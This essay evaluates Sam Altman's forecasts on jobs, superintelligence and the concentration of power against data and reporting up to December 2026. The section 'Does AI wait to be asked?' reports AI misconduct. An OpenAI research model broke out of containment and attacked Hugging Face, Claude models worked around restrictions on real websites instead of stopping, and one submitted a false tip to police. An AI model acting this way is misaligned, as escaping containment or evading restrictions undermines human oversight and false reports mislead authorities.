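The evidence so far supports the forecast for nurses. The United States had about 3.38 million registered nurses in May 2025 (RN411, 2026, *Nursing in America*), and official projections add an average of about 19,470 jobs a year until 2035 (Wagedex, 2026, *Registered nurses*). Only three occupations are projected to add more jobs (Peck and Davis, 2026, *Here are the top-growing jobs in the country*). Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can often prescribe drugs, are the fastest-growing occupation, with projected growth of 41% (Revell, 2026, *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade*).

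None of this evidence tests Altman's reason, which was that patients want a human connection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the growth in healthcare jobs to an ageing population and more chronic illness. Nurses also lift, wash and inject people, which a chatbot cannot do. Until robots can do these things cheaply, Altman could be right about nurses even if patients don't mind losing the human connection.

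### Testing the turnover figure

Altman began his broadest forecast with a figure he did not vouch for, that half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years. If the same fraction *r* of the jobs not yet changed changes each year, then (1 − *r*)^75 = 0.5, and *r* is about 0.9%. At that rate, 8.8% of jobs would change in ten years.

Altman did not say how large a burst he expected. The table shows what two possible sizes would require if the 75-year total stayed at 50%.

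| Jobs changed in the first 10 years | Yearly rate in those 10 years | Yearly rate in the next 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (no burst) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The larger the burst of job change, the slower later change must be to keep the long-run average at its historical rate. If a quarter of jobs changed by 2035, jobs would then have to change about a third more slowly than that rate until 2100. Altman gave no reason to expect this slowdown. It would make sense if AI were a single invention that employers eventually finished adopting, but much less sense if AI keeps improving and reaching new kinds of work.

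Nobody can check the total until 2100, but a burst should be visible sooner. If the 25% burst had begun with ChatGPT's launch, almost 10% of jobs would have changed by mid-2026, compared with about 3% at the historical rate.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for something like this with a dissimilarity index, which it calculates from a monthly government survey of households. The lab adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has risen or fallen, then halves the total to avoid counting each shift twice. If a town of 100 workers loses five support jobs and gains five nursing jobs, the index is 5%.

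In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and predated the widespread use of AI at work (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the same result as broad stability. The lab's June 2026 update still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. These findings show no sign of a burst of movement between occupations.

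However, the index would miss a burst of change within occupations. If all five support agents kept their job titles but spent their days checking an AI's answers, the index would stay at zero. Friedman makes this objection in *AI and jobs*, arguing that the tools for measuring work can't detect how AI has changed it. The index would also stay at zero if a nurse and a programmer swapped careers. It therefore tests Altman's forecast only if he meant people moving to different occupations, and even then only in part.

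*Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), by David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, measures similar shifts in American occupations back to 1880. It finds that the years from 1990 to 2017 were calmer than any earlier period it measures, with some signs of faster change since. There is therefore no single historical rate for the total to stay close to, and a return to an earlier rate would be reassuring only if it were like that of the 1990s rather than that of the decades when millions of people left farming.

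## Altman's other forecasts, and what AI has done since

Altman's customer support forecast to Carlson was milder than one he had given bankers in July 2025. At a Federal Reserve conference, he told Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice-chair for supervision, that some areas of the job market would be "totally, totally gone" (Tangermann, in *Fresh Customer Service Hell*). He also said that AI could already do everything a company's support agents could do and that it "does not make mistakes" (Tony, in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warn AI will wipe out jobs!*). No chatbot of the time fitted that description. With Carlson, he did not repeat the claim that AI makes no mistakes. He said only that "a lot of" support work would go, and made an exception for customers who want the right person.

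Altman had also reassured the bankers that entirely new classes of jobs would appear and that the outcome would look "somewhat like most of history". So before he spoke to Carlson, he was already combining alarming claims about particular jobs with calm ones about the total number of jobs.

### Tasks, jobs and dates

Altman's forecasts about work are easy to confuse, because some concern tasks and others concern jobs, and hardly any have a date.

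| When | What Altman forecast | Tasks or jobs | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Customer support "totally, totally gone" | Jobs | None |
| August 2025 | Some classes of jobs "totally go away" | Jobs | None |
| September 2025, to Carlson | Many current support workers lose their jobs | Jobs | None |
| September 2025, to *Die Welt* | AI does 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks | Tasks | "Not very distant future" |
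| October 2025 | AI mostly runs a whole division of OpenAI | Tasks, mainly decisions | A "small single-digit number of years" |
| October 2025 | AI does the chief executive's job better than Altman | A job | "Someday" |
| May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse" | Jobs | None |

*Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman made the August remark on a podcast, where he also said that a new graduate should feel like the luckiest in history. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the figure of 30% to 40% from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Altman said he could "easily imagine" it, which is weaker than predicting it.

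Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to employment, which also depends on demand. If AI took over 35% of an office's work, demand for its work would have to rise by about 54% to keep all the staff busy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the optimistic version of this argument in May 2026. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10%, and that part will expand to fill their time.

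In 2023, Altman told his Indian audience that making every programmer three times as efficient would come nowhere near meeting the world's demand for software (Fortune). By the time he spoke to Carlson, he would not say whether there would be more programming jobs or fewer.

### An AI chief executive

In the *Conversations with Tyler* episode "Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence", recorded on 17 October 2025, Altman said "shame on me" if OpenAI was not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Tyler Cowen suggested starting with a department, Altman said he meant the whole company.

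In July 2026 he said on another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO". This was only partly a reversal, though The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* presented it as one. Altman had already told Cowen that people trust other people much more than AI, even when that is irrational, and had imagined remaining OpenAI's public face while an AI made the decisions. His view of AI's abilities changed more. In October he expected AI to be "pretty good pretty soon" at most decisions, but in July he said that AIs seemed to struggle deeply with a kind of judgement that people are very good at.

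Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that Altman foresaw a point at which chief executives, presidents and top scientists could not do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. Altman had told Carlson that people would take the computer's advice or leave it. A president who cannot do the job without that advice is not really free to reject it, so keeping a human in the post might not preserve much human control.

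### What Altman took back in Sydney

On 26 May 2026 Altman spoke by video link to a Sydney conference held by Commonwealth Bank, which had cancelled its call-centre cuts nine months earlier. According to the bank's account, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he said OpenAI's predictions had been "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong" on social and economic effects. For example, he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong".

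Press reports disagree about how much else he withdrew. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) extended the admission to his projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs. *No AI ‘jobs apocalypse’ so far, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Davies, 2026) quoted the customer support forecast from the Carlson interview immediately before the admission, so readers could easily think Altman had taken it back. By contrast, The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reported, citing Reuters, that he conceded customer support would largely disappear.

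The Reuters report doesn't support either version. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) carries it, with the fullest quotations from the event, and Altman doesn't mention customer support in any of them. He doesn't mention it in the bank's account either, or in Morrissey's Australian wire report, *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*. The customer-service trade press had good reason to look for a retraction, but Willing (2026) quotes none in *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs*. Altman probably neither withdrew nor repeated the support forecast in Sydney.

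He came closer to weakening the forecast six days later, when he told CNBC (2026) that people buying a product "want to talk to a person at the company". That may be true of buyers, but someone disputing a bill may just want it fixed.

The forecast Altman did take back was not one he gave Carlson. The payroll data partly support it, since employment of young Americans in exposed jobs had fallen 19% behind by June 2026. Altman may have expected something much worse, but Claims Journal notes that he cited no job numbers. He also did not rule the forecast out, saying of the risk that "it still may".

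### Why he changed his mind

Altman gave his own experience as the reason. He had let an AI answer his emails and his messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and found it "surprisingly dehumanising". He went back to answering some himself and concluded that people care about dealing with people.

This is weak evidence about the job market. People who write to Sam Altman usually want to reach him specifically, which is the exception for "the right person" that he had already made to Carlson. Most people who phone their bank have no particular employee in mind. Altman had also made the general point before, as his reason for expecting nurses to keep their jobs.

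He gave CNBC two better arguments. First, he said the companies adopting AI most were also hiring most, but fast-growing companies tend to buy new tools and hire people at the same time, so AI need not be the cause. Second, he said he had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning that they do some things extremely well and others, including supervising long and complex work, badly. He wished OpenAI had said that an earlier model beat professionals at "small tasks" in 44 occupations, instead of implying that it beat them at the occupations themselves.

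AI's uneven abilities protect jobs only until the models improve, but people's preference for human company might last. Altman's case for calm therefore depends on how much of the labour market that preference protects, which he has not estimated.

Critics offered another explanation. OpenAI was about to file confidentially to go public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) noted that both men had softened their warnings as their companies prepared to go public. In *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*, published in *TIME*, Schneid (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed to public hostility towards AI and said it was hard to tell whether the industry had changed its forecasts or was "just trying to change the narrative".

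The share sale alone doesn't explain much, because investors might pay more for a company whose product replaces paid workers. Wildeford's explanation fits better. On CNBC, Altman imagined an AI company announcing that it would destroy all the jobs and become the most valuable company in the world, and called this "a terrible message". He clearly thinks about how job forecasts sound. But he could also have changed his mind, and he expressed some of his optimism a year before the share sale.

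### The superintelligence forecasts

Altman's predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to check, because more of them have dates. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

Two weeks after the Carlson interview, Altman told *Die Welt* he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that humans cannot. He also said that in a couple of years AI might make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence".

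In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them.

Altman gave much the same timeline at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. According to Outlook Business, he acknowledged that these projections could be wrong.

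### The record to December 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest test, because a proof is either correct or it isn't. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The model had started with about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, a very high rate for open research problems.

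In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, open since the late 1970s. Both came with computer-checkable versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

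| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that work out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Met |
| Robots that do real-world tasks | June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Models that do things humans cannot | September 2025 | 2030 | Met, on an ordinary reading |
| An AI research intern at OpenAI | October 2025 | September 2026 | Due, but too vague to score |
| An automated AI researcher at OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
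| Early superintelligence | February 2026 | About 2028 | Not yet due |
| Most intellectual capacity inside data centres | February 2026 | End of 2028 | Not yet due, and no agreed measure |

Altman's 2030 forecast came true about four years early. Mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to find these proofs, which is what most people would mean by something humans cannot do. Nobody can prove that humans would never have found them, but by that standard the forecast could never come true.

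Whether this amounts to superintelligence depends on the definition. The proofs come close to passing the test Altman gave *Die Welt*, but in New Delhi he spoke of systems that would run a major company better than any executive and do research better than top scientists. The usual definition is broader still, and Altman's comments in June and July 2026 about poor supervision and poor judgement suggest that AI did not yet meet it.

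The research intern is the hardest goal to score, because interns vary a great deal and Altman's announcement gave no test that an outsider could apply. In the month the goal was due, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI was surpassing humans at key tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns AI Is Beating Humans at Key Tasks* (2026), but this doesn't establish that OpenAI had such an intern.

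The best available measure comes from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, a system that leads a quarter of the work under supervision sounds like at least an intern. If OpenAI was near Anthropic's level, it probably met the spirit of its goal.

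Altman also predicted in March 2026 that companies would very soon trust agents with tasks lasting several days or weeks. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that in September, dozens of its agents, directed by one researcher, finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The forecast has therefore come true for at least some mathematics. The result also weakens one reason Altman gave in June for calm about jobs, that models are bad at supervising long and complex work, although a person was still in charge.

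### Does AI wait to be asked?

Altman told Carlson that AI does nothing unless somebody asks. He has since predicted that this will change. In Sydney he said it would soon be possible to have an AI "that is always running", and he told CNBC that it would work for its user in the background all the time. Somebody would still have to switch it on and give it goals, but wouldn't have to ask for each thing it did.

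Agents have already done things that nobody asked for. IBTimes UK reported that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI research model broke out of its containment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

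In one case, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

Taken literally, Altman's statement is consistent with these cases. Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, so somebody had set the models to work. But his statement was reassuring because it implied that people decide what AI does, and a person who asks an agent to complete a test has not asked it to mislead the police.

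### Who ends up with the power

Altman told Carlson that he used to worry about AI concentrating power but now expected it to make everyone more capable. Five months later, in New Delhi, he warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In an April essay he wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies (Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*).

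He could hold both views, since he told Carlson that his expectation might shift, and warning about centralisation is not the same as forecasting it. But the New Delhi speech undermines the evidence he gave Carlson, which was the number of people using chatbots to get more done. In the speech he said that people needed "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth. By that standard, a large number of users shows only that many people have the tools.

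His remarks about labour are more worrying. In March 2026 he said that capitalism had relied on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance would shift if people in many jobs could not outwork a computer chip. He added that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it. In that case, owners of data centres would gain bargaining power and employees would lose it, even if every employee had a chatbot.

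AI companies also have models that the public cannot use. Altman had said by September 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. The model behind the October 2026 mathematics manuscripts was also unreleased, so only OpenAI could choose which 4,000 problems to try it on, though anyone could read the proofs.

Competition is the best argument on Altman's side. He told CNBC he was confident that no single company would take the whole market, because the world would demand several providers of something so important. Rival companies released the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which suggests that no company has a commanding lead. That makes rule by one company less likely, but a few companies could still hold most of the power.

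### Warnings about risk

Altman told CNBC in June 2026 that countries could compete over the economic benefits of AI but should not treat its largest dangers as a race. He listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control of AI systems among those dangers, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for cooperation. He had also raised the biological risk with Carlson, but said he worried most about "unknown unknowns".

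In August Altman criticised the AI industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, and argued that it should talk about personal freedom and empowerment (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). But two weeks later, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warned that "no one is prepared" for what AI was becoming able to do.
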